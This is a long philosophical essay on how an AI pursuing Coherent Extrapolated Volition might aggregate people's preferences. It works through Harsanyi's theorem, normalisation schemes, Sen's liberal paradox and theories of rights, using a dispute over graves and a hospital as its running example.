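A procedure that gives nobody a veto needs another way to decide when a minority should prevail. Yudkowsky would let a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity counter a slight, muddled one held by 60%. The simplest way to do this is to add up everyone's gains and losses. If each of the 60% would gain one unit from a plan and each of the 10% would lose more than six, the losses exceed the gains. But the sum is meaningful only if a unit is the same for everybody, which requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's preference is stronger than another's.

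### The hill with utilities

Suppose the procedure has worked out von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for Amina, Boris and Chitra, scaled from 0 for each person's worst option to 1 for their best. Boris's utilities rise with the number of lives saved. Chitra minds K and H less here than in the earlier two-person example.

| | K | M | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Boris | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
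| Chitra | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.85 | 0 |

K wins, although Boris and Chitra both prefer H. Each of them would gain 0.4 if H replaced K, but Amina would lose 0.95, which is more than their combined gain of 0.8.

The scores describe choices between lotteries. Giving Amina such scores assumes that she would accept a small enough risk to the graves to save more lives, so a strict lexical priority for the graves needs separate treatment.

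### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities that doesn't begin with any claim about strength of feeling. His theorem, which Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state and extend, has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so person i has a utility function uᵢ.
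- The collective preferences satisfy the same axioms, so they have a utility function u₀.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective preferences are indifferent too. This is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that the collective utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones plus a constant:

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

If the collective preferences also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every individual does, the weights can all be chosen to be non-negative.

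The idea of the proof is short.

1. Describe each lottery by the list of everyone's expected utilities. The list for K is (1, 0.6, 0.4).
2. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference they have the same collective utility. Collective utility therefore depends only on the list.
3. A coin toss between two lotteries has a list halfway between theirs. Its collective utility is also halfway between theirs, because expected utility is an average. The same holds for any other odds.
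4. A function that always behaves like this has no curvature. Raising Amina's utility by 0.1 adds the same amount to the collective utility wherever one starts, and the rate at which it does so is her weight.

Rules that don't add utilities can therefore choose an option that everyone likes less than another available one. Suppose an AI scores each outcome by the utility of the least satisfied person and maximises the expected score. Amina, Boris and Chitra each rate a compromise plan at 0.5. A coin toss between K and H gives them expected utilities of 0.525, 0.8 and 0.6, so all three prefer the coin toss. But the least satisfied person has 0.4 under K and 0.05 under H, so the AI gives the coin toss an expected score of 0.225 and chooses the compromise.

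The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes from such cases that an AI acting for humanity must maximise a weighted sum. It argues that adding a term for equality could lead the AI to make a choice humanity unanimously rejects. It also argues that people value equality because they are averse to risk, and that their utilities already reflect this aversion. That explanation would not satisfy someone who thinks unequal treatment is wrong even when nobody is taking a risk.

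The premise about collective preferences is easier to doubt than the post suggests. One commenter imagined two agents, one that wants most of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants it turned into staples. Left alone, they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off in expectation has to prefer a fair coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser can do that, because a coin toss can't have a higher expected utility than both of its outcomes. According to the same discussion, Yudkowsky proposed letting a coin toss determine the AI's utility function, which gives each agent a fair chance and leaves the AI with preferences an expected-utility maximiser can have afterwards. The commenter found this unsatisfying because the resulting AI wouldn't embody what the two agents jointly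 wanted.

An AI that had only estimates of people's utilities would sometimes go slightly against a unanimous preference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that this needn't undermine the theorem, because collective preferences that nearly satisfy the Pareto condition are close to a weighted sum of people's utilities.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A rule that gives Amina a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 meets all three premises. Every weight would have to be positive if we also required the collective to prefer one option to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference, but Boris's weight could still be a billionth of Amina's.

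### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem is only a representation theorem, a result about how certain preferences can be written down. As Hilary Greaves summarises their case in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but he did not connect those utilities with well-being.

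Boris's score for K records which gambles he would take, so a cautious person would give K a higher score than a bold person who enjoyed it just as much. If Boris's well-being under K is 0.36 on a scale where H is 1, his utility is the square root of his well-being, and adding utilities means adding square roots. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that the objection treats von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as ordinal, so the numbers mean nothing beyond the preferences they represent, while utilitarianism needs a scale that measures real amounts.

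Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise numerical meaning of its own that utilities could fail to match. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply to Sen on his own terms. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of well-being, and show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must judge outcomes by a weighted version of that sum.

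CEV partly avoids the objection because it is supposed to follow what people want, whether or not getting it makes them better off. But Yudkowsky's measure of coherence rises with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and willingness to gamble doesn't measure either. Two people could make the same choices between all lotteries even though one cares passionately about the outcomes and the other only mildly. Giving them different weights would be consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem provides no reason for the AI to do so.

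### Removing the rubbish tip

One way to set the weights is to scale each person's preferences from 0 to 1, which economists call the zero-one rule or range normalisation. It looks fair because the gap between best and worst options is the same for everyone. Now suppose the procedure drops the rubbish tip, which nobody wants, and rescales the remaining options.

| | K | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
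| Boris | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chitra | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.67 |

Now H wins, a reversal like the one in the two-person example. Without the tip, the difference between K and H grows from 0.4 to 0.8 for him and from 0.4 to 0.67 for Chitra. Amina's grows only from 0.95 to 1, because she already thought H almost as bad as the tip. K had won, keeping her graves safe, only because the list included an option that the other two hated.

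If the list is reduced to two options, everyone who has a preference scores one option 1 and the other 0, however little they care, so adding scores gives the same result as a majority vote. Yudkowsky's 10% would lose to the 60%. In the hill example, scaling each pair separately brings back the majority cycle.

### Equal say

The same problem arises when a person is unsure which moral theory is true. The person might choose the act with the highest expected "choice-worthiness", an average of how strongly each theory favours the act, weighted by how likely the person thinks each theory is to be true. This requires a common scale for theories, just as adding utilities requires one for people. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare ways to construct such a scale, and intend their arguments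 to apply to comparisons between people as well.

Sen had dismissed range normalisation as only one of several equally symmetrical methods. One could instead equalise the distance between each person's average option and their worst. Andrew Sepielli asked why we shouldn't equalise the distance between the average and the best. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour equalising the variance, the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean. These methods give the following totals for the original four plans.

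| What is 1 for every person | K | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.85 |
| Average minus worst | 5.35 | 3.12 | 3.53 |
| Best minus average | 3.56 | 3.42 | 3.95 |
| Variance | 5.15 | 4.25 | 5.01 |

K wins easily by the method Sen mentioned, wins narrowly by range and variance, and loses to H by Sepielli's method. The results differ because Amina has one very good option and three poor ones, so her average is close to her worst. The method Sen mentioned equalises that small distance across people, which magnifies all her preferences, while Sepielli's method shrinks them.

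Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge such methods by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories a person finds equally likely should have equal influence on what she does. They reject the two methods based on the average because each treats a view differently from its mirror image. A view with a few extremely good options should have as much say as one with a few extremely bad ones.

They reject range normalisation because it gives too much power to views that sort almost everything into two classes, as many prohibitions do. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best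 and worst outcomes the same size for both theories, so one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would still have to if she were only 0.000001% confident in absolutism.

If shares of the population replace degrees of confidence, a tiny minority of absolutists could decide nearly every ordinary question that touched their prohibition. Some believers would think that right, but for everyone else it is close to the veto that adding up strengths of preference was supposed to avoid.

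Variance normalisation limits the influence of such views without removing it. Suppose Amina gives 0 to any option that disturbs a grave and 1 to any other, and a share p of all options disturb one. Her standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is √(p(1 − p)). If half of all options disturb a grave, a violation lowers her score by 2 standard deviations. If only 1% do, it lowers her score by about 10. A prohibition that excludes fewer options therefore counts for more whenever it applies, which fits Yudkowsky's wish to require less consensus for ruling out a narrow range of futures. Both approaches share a weakness, since someone has to decide how to count the options.

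Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define "equal say" precisely in two ways and derive normalisation methods from each. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation because it is the only method that follows from reasonable assumptions under both definitions. They also prove that any method that rescales for each new choice can produce cycles, as range normalisation does in the hill example. They recommend fixing the scale once, over all the choices the agent might face, weighted by how likely those choices were before the agent had any evidence. Removing the rubbish tip from the list then has no effect. This approach also doesn't reduce Yudkowsky's example to a majority vote, because the 60% may care much more about other matters than about this one.

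Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tried variance normalisation on software agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They trained the agents on simple versions of the trolley problem, dividing each agent's confidence between moral theories. They compared variance normalisation with a scheme that gives each theory a budget of votes. Under this scheme, the theories voted tactically. A theory that only slightly preferred an option might put all its votes on it, so a compromise that no theory ranked first could never win. Variance normalisation avoided this problem but was more easily swayed by irrelevant options.

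No choice of scale removes every such fault. The LessWrong post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, apart from dictatorship, every normalisation that respects the Pareto condition violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and can be manipulated by lying. With the original four plans, Boris could make H win by claiming that K was worth 0.4 to him instead of 0.6. A procedure that read his mind would catch the lie, but its result would still depend on which options were listed.

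### How much Amina should count

Suppose the tip stays on the list and the procedure multiplies Amina's scores by a weight w. K then totals w + 1 and H totals 0.05w + 1.8, so K wins when w is more than about 0.84. When w is above 6, the full collective ranking is the same as Amina's.

If Amina's weight is finite, though, enough other people's wishes can outweigh the graves, which is what she denies when she calls them sacred. At a weight of 1, one more person like Boris is enough to put H ahead. At a weight of 1,000, it takes 2,375 people like Boris. Only an unlimited weight would always protect the graves, and that would make Amina decisive whenever graves were at stake.

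The LessWrong post suggests that the AI deal with utility monsters by multiplying their utilities by a small number. The same remedy would reduce the weight of Amina's preferences, and she could fairly ask how the AI tells a monster from a person with a sacred duty, since their utilities don't distinguish them. A designer could decide that duties deserve more weight than appetites, but that would be the designer's own moral judgement.

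### Asking people to compare lives

Another way to find the common scale is to use people's own preferences. Someone might prefer being Amina with a hospital over the graves to being Boris with fewer patients saved. Philosophers call preferences like this, between being different people in different situations, extended preferences. Harsanyi believed that everyone would have the same extended preferences, in which case those preferences would settle how different people's gains and losses compare.

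Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, consider what follows if people's extended preferences differ. A theory must then aggregate these preferences to get the scale it needs for aggregating ordinary ones. Adler had proposed the unanimity rule for this purpose. Greaves and Lederman object that a single rational, well-informed person who thinks education is a curse would prevent the rule from counting a life with more education as better. In any sizeable country, nearly all comparisons would fail this way.

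Other rules run into trouble too. Building on Weymark's oligarchy theorem, they prove that if people's extended preferences can vary enough, everyone has a veto under any rule that satisfies Independence and the Pareto condition, treats people alike and makes "better than" transitive. Using utilities instead of rankings doesn't help unless we also drop Independence.

Greaves and Lederman therefore advise supporters of extended preferences to give up Independence. The Borda count would do that, but it relies on an option's position in each person's ranking, and anyone willing to rely on positions could have compared people that way from the start. They find the Kemeny–Young rule more promising. It picks the collective ranking that contradicts people's rankings on the fewest pairs. Applied directly to the hill case without Dara, the rule produces a three-way tie between Amina's, Boris's and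 Chitra's rankings. Greaves and Lederman would want a version that used utilities, but they don't supply one.

They also list objections to the zero-one rule. If the only choice is which ice cream to have, the rule implies that the choice matters as much to John as to Kate, even when Kate plainly cares far more. Scaling over every conceivable option avoids this, but it isn't clear that this set of options has definite boundaries.

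Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with giving up Independence, because it applies to one profile of preferences at a time and lets the weights change when the preferences do. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) proves a version that covers many profiles together, but Greaves and Lederman point out that such versions rely on a condition much like Independence.

Extended preferences seem unlikely to help at all with moral disagreements. If Amina and Boris were asked whether it is worse to be Amina under H or Boris under K, Amina would probably think of the graves and Boris of the forty people who die. Their answers would repeat the dispute that the common scale was meant to settle.

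### How one person's gap spreads

Dara has two functions, both scaled from 0 to 1 like the others. Her function for the graves is K 1, M 0.5, H 0, W 0, and her function for lives is K 0.6, M 0.5, H 1, W 0. Adding each separately to the other three people's totals gives two collective functions.

| | K | M | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Dara's graves function | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.85 | 0 |
| With Dara's lives function | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.85 | 0 |

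If the collective ranking puts one plan above another only when both functions agree, it doesn't rank K against H or M against H. The other three people can rank every pair, and their totals put K first, but once Dara joins, the collective ranking is identical to Dara's.

Other people can close the gap if they care enough, so this is not quite a veto. With three more people like Boris, H would beat K on both functions. But each additional person like Dara makes the gap harder to close. The two functions differ by 1.4 in how far they put K ahead of H, and each such person adds another 1.4 to that difference.

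The gap carries over to the collective preferences only if the procedure keeps both of Dara's functions. Danan and colleagues prove that when preferences have gaps but meet the other axioms, the Pareto condition requires every collective utility function to be a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set, apart from a technical qualification. The collective preferences needn't include all such sums, so they can have fewer gaps than the people they represent. An AI could keep only the sum with Dara's lives function and rank H first, treating Dara like Boris, without going against a unanimous preference. Its collective preferences could also have more gaps than anyone's. If it kept sums with every possible set of weights, it would follow the unanimity rule.

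Discarding half of what Dara cares about looks like a misrepresentation. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, identify a kind of agreement that the Pareto condition doesn't cover. If some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare them, nobody thinks B is at least as good as A. They require the collective preferences to respect this agreement too. They prove that, provided everyone definitely prefers some outcome to some other (such as K to the rubbish tip), each combination of people's functions must appear in the collective set with some weights. An AI under this condition couldn't delete Dara's graves function. If everyone were like Dara, it would have to leave K and H unranked too.

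The weights may still differ between combinations, and Dara's may even be zero in one of them. Danan and colleagues note that a condition resembling Independence makes the weights separate from the choice of functions, but also forces the collective preferences to use everyone's whole set. They left open whether a weaker condition would keep the weights separate and still allow some gaps to be closed. Such a condition would be useful to an AI that had to choose between H and K, though Dara might not want it.

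### Lexical priority in a sum

Representing Amina's strict view takes an ordered list of numbers. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) extends Harsanyi's theorem to such preferences and to preferences that don't rank every pair of options. It keeps only lottery independence and the requirement that preferences be reflexive and transitive.

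One of their examples is a person who cares about fame, love and money. She can't rank one unit of fame against one of love, but she prefers two units of either to one of the other. She values both infinitely more than money. Their theorem covers such cases by representing each person's utility as several ordered lists. One option then ranks at least as high as another if it does so on every list.

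Adding up utilities also requires a condition for options that someone can't rank. In its simplest form, if one person can't rank two options and everyone else finds them equally good, the collective preferences leave them unranked too. With this and the usual Pareto conditions, the collective preferences are again a sum of individual utilities. This holds even for an infinite population, which matters if future generations count.

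The drawback of this generality is that there are now more ways to compare people. Suppose Amina's list has a score for the graves (K 1, M 0.5, H 0, W 0) followed by lives, and Boris needs only a single number. The collective list can include Boris's number in either place.

- If Boris's number goes in the second place, the graves come first for everyone. K beats H however many people like Boris there are.
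- If it goes in the first place, it is added to Amina's score for the graves. K beats H against one Boris, by 1.6 to 1, but loses against three, by 2.8 to 3.

Both arrangements satisfy the theorem, and both represent Amina's preferences exactly. In the second, no number of lives would persuade Amina to give up the graves, yet three people who want the hospital can outweigh her. A value can be infinitely important within one person's preferences without being infinitely important compared with other people's. Whether the graves are sacred for the group again depends on Amina's weight, which the theorem does not settle.

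### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, Philippe Mongin in 1995 and several others proved that it fails without this assumption. If people have different beliefs as well as different values, collective preferences can't in general both maximise expected utility and satisfy the Pareto condition, except under a dictatorship.

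Suppose a survey will show whether a royal tomb lies under the hill. Someone proposes to leave the hill untouched (K) if the tomb is there and to build the large hospital (H) if it isn't. Amina is 90% sure there is a tomb, and Boris is 90% sure there isn't. A compromise would put a hospital on a neighbouring field. Amina scores this compromise at 0.85 and Boris scores it at 0.9.

| | Conditional plan | Neighbouring field |
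|---|---|---|
| Amina, by her own beliefs | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 | 0.85 |
| Boris, by his own beliefs | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Sum, by any shared beliefs | Between 1.05 and 1.6 | 1.75 |

Both prefer the conditional plan because each expects to win. An AI that adds their utilities prefers the neighbouring field, however likely it thinks the tomb is, because K is worth 1.6 to the two of them together and H only 1.05. To respect their agreement, the AI would have to act as if both were right about the tomb.

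Extrapolation offers a natural solution, because Harsanyi's theorem applies again once Amina and Boris share the same probabilities. If they knew what the survey would find, one of them would reject the conditional plan. If they knew only that the chances were even, both would reject it, since it would be worth 0.525 to Amina and 0.8 to Boris. In the comments on the post about Harsanyi and CEV, its author similarly replies that the Pareto condition could refer to what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also assume one set of probabilities when they compare people, and say that anyone who wants to aggregate preferences has to do so.

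A commenter answered that this depends on whether people have common priors, the probabilities they start from before seeing any evidence. Two people who learn the same facts can still disagree if they began with different priors. For example, a believer who takes scripture as evidence that the dead will rise may keep disagreeing with a neighbour who doesn't about what a disturbed grave means, however much archaeology they both learn. The AI could use its own probabilities instead of theirs, but the believer could then rightly say that it had aggregated her values without her faith.

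Even shared probabilities may not be enough. Danan and colleagues cite a result that the impossibility returns among people with the same beliefs if they aren't neutral about ambiguity, for example if they prefer known odds to unknown ones. Many people have that preference, and someone who guards a burial ground might well regard it as a duty to avoid unknown risks to the graves. More knowledge would leave fewer unknown odds, but that duty could survive extrapolation if any remained.

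## Obligations about how other people live

Amina's duty to the dead is harder to accommodate than one that governs only her own conduct, because she wants nobody to build over the graves. Many other sacred duties also concern what other people do. Believers may think they must keep strangers out of a shrine, prevent blasphemy, or see that a whole town rests on the holy day. Boris might object that whether he works that day is his own business.

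*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves that no rule can always both follow everyone's wishes where they agree and leave private matters to the person concerned.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen's condition for individual freedom, minimal liberalism, requires only that at least two people each be decisive over one pair of options, meaning that the collective ranking of that pair always follows that person's preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two options that differ only in which side a person sleeps on. Sen proved that any rule that accepts every profile of individual preferences and meets both this condition and the Pareto condition will sometimes rank options in a cycle.

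Sen's example concerns *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries had banned as obscene. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
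| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. The collective ranking therefore puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. So "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto condition, "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

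Each option now ranks below another, so the rule can't pick any of them without going against either a right or a unanimous preference.

The result holds even when the two private choices have no option in common. Suppose one person is decisive between a and b and another between c and d. The first ranks d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c and the second ranks b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a. Their rights put a above b and c above d, and both prefer b to c and d to a, so the four rankings form the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a.

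Most ways around Arrow's theorem don't help here. Sen's proof doesn't use Independence, so dropping that condition changes nothing. Allowing gaps in the collective ranking doesn't help either, because the two conditions require every ranking in the cycle. Sen also thought that comparing people's welfare wouldn't help much. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, shows that such comparisons can solve the problem if people don't use their rights when doing so would be unjust to whoever is worst off. But in a religious dispute, someone would have to judge whether it is worse to watch a desecration or to have to stop one's work.

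### A holy day at the market

Suppose Amina and Boris share a market stall. Amina's religion forbids work on one day of the week, and she thinks the rule applies to everyone. If only one of them breaks it, she would rather it be her, because she would atone and Boris wouldn't. Boris thinks the rule is a superstition that narrows people's lives. He wants them both to work, and if only one of them does, he wants it to be Amina, so that she learns that nothing terrible happens.

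| What happens | Amina's ranking | Boris's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both rest | 1st | 4th |
| Only Amina works | 2nd | 2nd |
| Only Boris works | 3rd | 3rd |
| Both work | 4th | 1st |

Suppose Amina and Boris may each decide whether to work. Under Amina's right, "both rest" ranks above "only Amina works", and under Boris's right, "only Boris works" ranks above "both rest". Both of them prefer "only Amina works" to "only Boris works", so these three outcomes form a cycle. The fourth outcome, "both work", ranks below "only Boris works" under Amina's right, so every outcome ranks below another.

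It would be strange to honour this unanimous preference, because the only person who considers the day sacred would have to work, and Amina and Boris support this for opposite reasons. More knowledge needn't change either of their minds. Letting people describe the same events in their own terms, so that Boris's private choice is an offence against God for Amina, doesn't help either. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved a version of Sen's theorem that allows for such differences of perspective.

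In a large population, somebody would probably object to sending Amina to work, and the Pareto condition applies only when everyone agrees. But CEV doesn't require unanimity, so other people's wishes could override private choices far more often than Sen's theorem requires.

### Rights that come before the ranking

Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that rights have no place in a collective ranking. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, Nozick writes that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights as they choose. A collective ranking may then be used to choose among the remaining possibilities, "if there are any choices left to make". Once Amina rests and Boris works, the AI has nothing left to rank, so no cycle arises.

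This reply fully protects Amina's own observance but gives no weight to her belief that Boris should rest. A vote would have counted that belief, though she might have lost.

It also depends heavily on where one person's rights end and another's begin. Worshippers can keep strangers out of a shrine they own, but strangers may have a right to enter if it stands on common land. Nozick settles such questions with a theory of property. CEV is supposed to take its answers from people's volitions, and people who disagree about the shrine will probably also disagree about who owns it.

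Nozick's remark led several economists to describe rights as moves in a game, as Suzumura recounts. In a 1992 paper reprinted in Suzumura's collection, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura explain why they think Sen's definition doesn't fit the ordinary idea of a right. A conformist and a non-conformist each own a white shirt and a blue one, and neither knows what the other wants or will wear. The conformist's preferences, from best to worst, are:

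- both wear white
- both wear blue
- he wears blue and the other man wears white
- he wears white and the other man wears blue

If the conformist is cautious, he wears blue, which rules out the outcome he likes least. The non-conformist least wants them both to wear blue, so if he is cautious, he wears white. The conformist therefore wears blue and the non-conformist white, although the conformist would have preferred both to wear white. If the conformist's right to choose his shirt made him decisive between these two outcomes, as Sen's definition suggests, this result would violate that right even though he chose his shirt freely.

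The three economists propose instead that a right is a power over one feature of the world. They model this with a "game form", which lists the actions open to each person and specifies the outcome of every combination of actions. People have their rights if they can freely choose from their own lists, whatever they prefer and whatever results. The economists think the right to choose one's religion has the same structure as the right to choose one's shirt.

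The account matches common sense better but still conflicts with the Pareto condition. At the market stall, Amina prefers to rest whatever Boris does, and Boris prefers to work whatever Amina does. If both choose freely, only Boris works, though both would have preferred that only Amina worked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gaertner and his co-authors believe that the conflict persists under virtually every plausible concept of rights.

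Game forms would suit an AI that set background rules for the world and left outcomes to people. But somebody must still write the lists of what each person may do, and Amina and Boris disagree about whether Boris's list should include opening the stall in front of the temple.

### Trading rights away

People usually escape a prisoner's dilemma by making a deal, and Gibbard's solution to Sen's paradox allows such deals by making rights alienable, meaning their holders may give them up. In his system, a person waives a right when using it would set off a chain of responses, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, that leaves her with something she likes no better than what she would have had otherwise.

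Suppose the current plan is that only Amina works. She could use her right to rest, but Boris would then use his right to work, and she would end up with her third choice instead of her second. She therefore waives her right. Boris could insist on working beside her, but she would then stop working, which he would like less than the current plan, so he waives that right too. The plan therefore survives. Gibbard proved that his system never conflicts with the Pareto condition.

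The proof depends on the details of the waiver. Jerry Kelly objected that a person has no reason to give up a right if using it would do her no harm, and proposed that she waive it only when using it would leave her worse off. Suzumura proved that no rule that works for every profile can honour rights under Kelly's revisions.

Amina may also lack the authority to make the trade. If her duty is a side constraint, she may agree that one repentant sinner is a better outcome than one unrepentant sinner and still refuse to sin. An AI that inferred from her ranking of outcomes that she waives her right would in effect give up her holy day on her behalf. Gibbard's system works best when rights protect things people simply want, such as a quiet evening, and both sides would gladly trade them.

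### People who withdraw their own preferences

Sen preferred to restrict the Pareto condition. In 1976 he suggested that people might not want all their preferences to count. Someone might be sorry to see a neighbour work on the holy day and still think that this feeling should not affect what the neighbour may do. Sen called a person liberal if she asks the procedure to count only those of her preferences that are compatible with everyone else's choices about their own affairs.

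One liberal is enough to prevent the cycle, provided that the rights don't conflict. Suppose Boris still thinks it would do Amina good to work but doesn't want this opinion to count. The preference for sending Amina to work then no longer counts as unanimous, and the collective ranking can follow their rights, so Amina rests and Boris works.

This fits CEV well, since CEV already leaves out desires that people wouldn't want it to use. Suzumura distinguishes active liberals, who know which of their preferences they want to withhold, from passive liberals, who know only that they want to respect others' rights and so leave the details to a well-informed umpire. An AI that modelled people's minds could be that umpire.

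How much Amina loses by withdrawing her wish about Boris depends on her tradition. If she thinks that God values only freely chosen rest, she gives up nothing sacred. If she thinks that God holds the whole town responsible for its sins, withdrawing the wish would itself be a sin. Boris's restraint alone would still prevent the cycle, but the procedure would then be consistent without giving her duty any effect.

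### Excluding preferences about other people

A designer could exclude such preferences without waiting for anyone to withdraw them. Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person will enjoy or have themselves, from external preferences, about what others should have. He thought that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer's interests count more than once. If they vote for the pool because they think theatre is immoral, actors and their audiences lose out because their neighbours disapprove of them.

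Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, covering only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and resentment. He traced the duty to satisfy people's preferences to goodwill towards them, and argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. This exclusion would do little to protect Boris, because Amina bears him no malice. The most determined persecutors have often believed that they were saving souls. CEV would also already remove much of the malice, since few people wish to be more spiteful than they are. People who want others to suffer as a deserved punishment are harder to classify, and they matter more in bargaining.

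Dworkin's wider exclusion can help or harm a minority, as two invented disputes in a town of a hundred people show.

| Dispute | Counting every preference | Leaving out external preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ninety believers would each lose 1 unit if shops opened on the holy day, and ten shopkeepers would each lose 5 if they had to close | The shops close, by 90 to 50 | The shops open |
| Ten believers would each lose 20 units if people swam in a sacred pool, and ninety swimmers would each lose 1 if they couldn't | Nobody swims, by 200 to 90 | People swim |

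In the dispute about shops, the exclusion keeps a majority from imposing its religion on people who don't share it, but in the dispute about the pool it removes a small religion's only protection. The ten believers want the pool left alone and don't want to use it themselves, so their preference concerns only what other people may do there.

The exclusion would also change whose preferences count in the dispute over the hill. Amina wants nothing for herself from the graves, and Boris isn't sick. If both count as having external preferences, the decision rests on people who would use a hospital or clinic. The sick have strong personal preferences for the plan that saves the most lives, but the dead have none that CEV counts, because it extrapolates only living people. H might then win by a wide margin without anyone having weighed the graves against the lives. The exclusion would have favoured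 one moral view by limiting whose wishes are collected, even though it seemed neutral.

Dworkin admitted that the two kinds of preference can be hard to separate, since a personal preference may depend on an external one. If Amina can't pray in peace while the market is open, her wish for quiet is personal, but she might not mind the noise if she didn't think opening the market was sinful. Excluding her wish would exclude part of how she wants her own life to go.

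A designer therefore has to decide whether to count preferences about other people's lives, and either choice has a serious drawback. Leaving them out removes the duties that some traditions hold highest, while counting them lets a large enough majority decide how a minority may live, including what it may do on its own holy days.

### The exchange about inalienable rights

Yudkowsky discussed that second danger in the questions and answers at the end of his 2004 paper. He had admitted that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest. He had also imagined a selfish majority allowing anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, because that majority would lose nothing under the rule. A questioner, Christian Rovner, found this very uncomfortable.

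Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. He argued that an AI could learn about such rights only by asking the people who believe in them, and that if most extrapolated people didn't recognise a right, the majority's view might prevail. He saw no way to prevent this that didn't amount to taking over the world. Rovner said a minority's view of its rights should govern its own members but no one else. Yudkowsky answered that building this in would impose Rovner's libertarianism on humankind.

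He also gave a practical reason for starting with a collective procedure. People who decide together can later choose a world in which each person's volition governs their own life. If the AI gave each person that control from the start, he thought, nobody could ever change the rules for how individuals interact. He said he would have preferred to start with individual freedom if that choice could be reversed. He guessed that humanity would soon adopt a Bill of Rights, perhaps a permanent one, but he wouldn't write it himself because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

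The claim about taking over the world is the weakest part of this argument. Yudkowsky concedes elsewhere in the paper that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The programmers already decide whose minds to extrapolate, what counts as knowing more, and how much agreement is enough. A right to work on any day of the week would go further by settling a question about how people should live. A rule that nobody may lose their place in later rounds would only ensure that the procedure keeps consulting everyone it set out to consult. Yudkowsky objects that this kind of addition complicates the design and might exclude something sensible.

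Rovner also noticed a gap in the reasoning. An AI may have to learn about rights from people, but it doesn't follow that it should count how many people believe in each one. It could instead ask everyone which matters they claim for themselves and honour every claim that is compatible with the others. This would protect Amina's rest but not her wish that Boris rest too, so it would favour people whose sacred duties concern only themselves.

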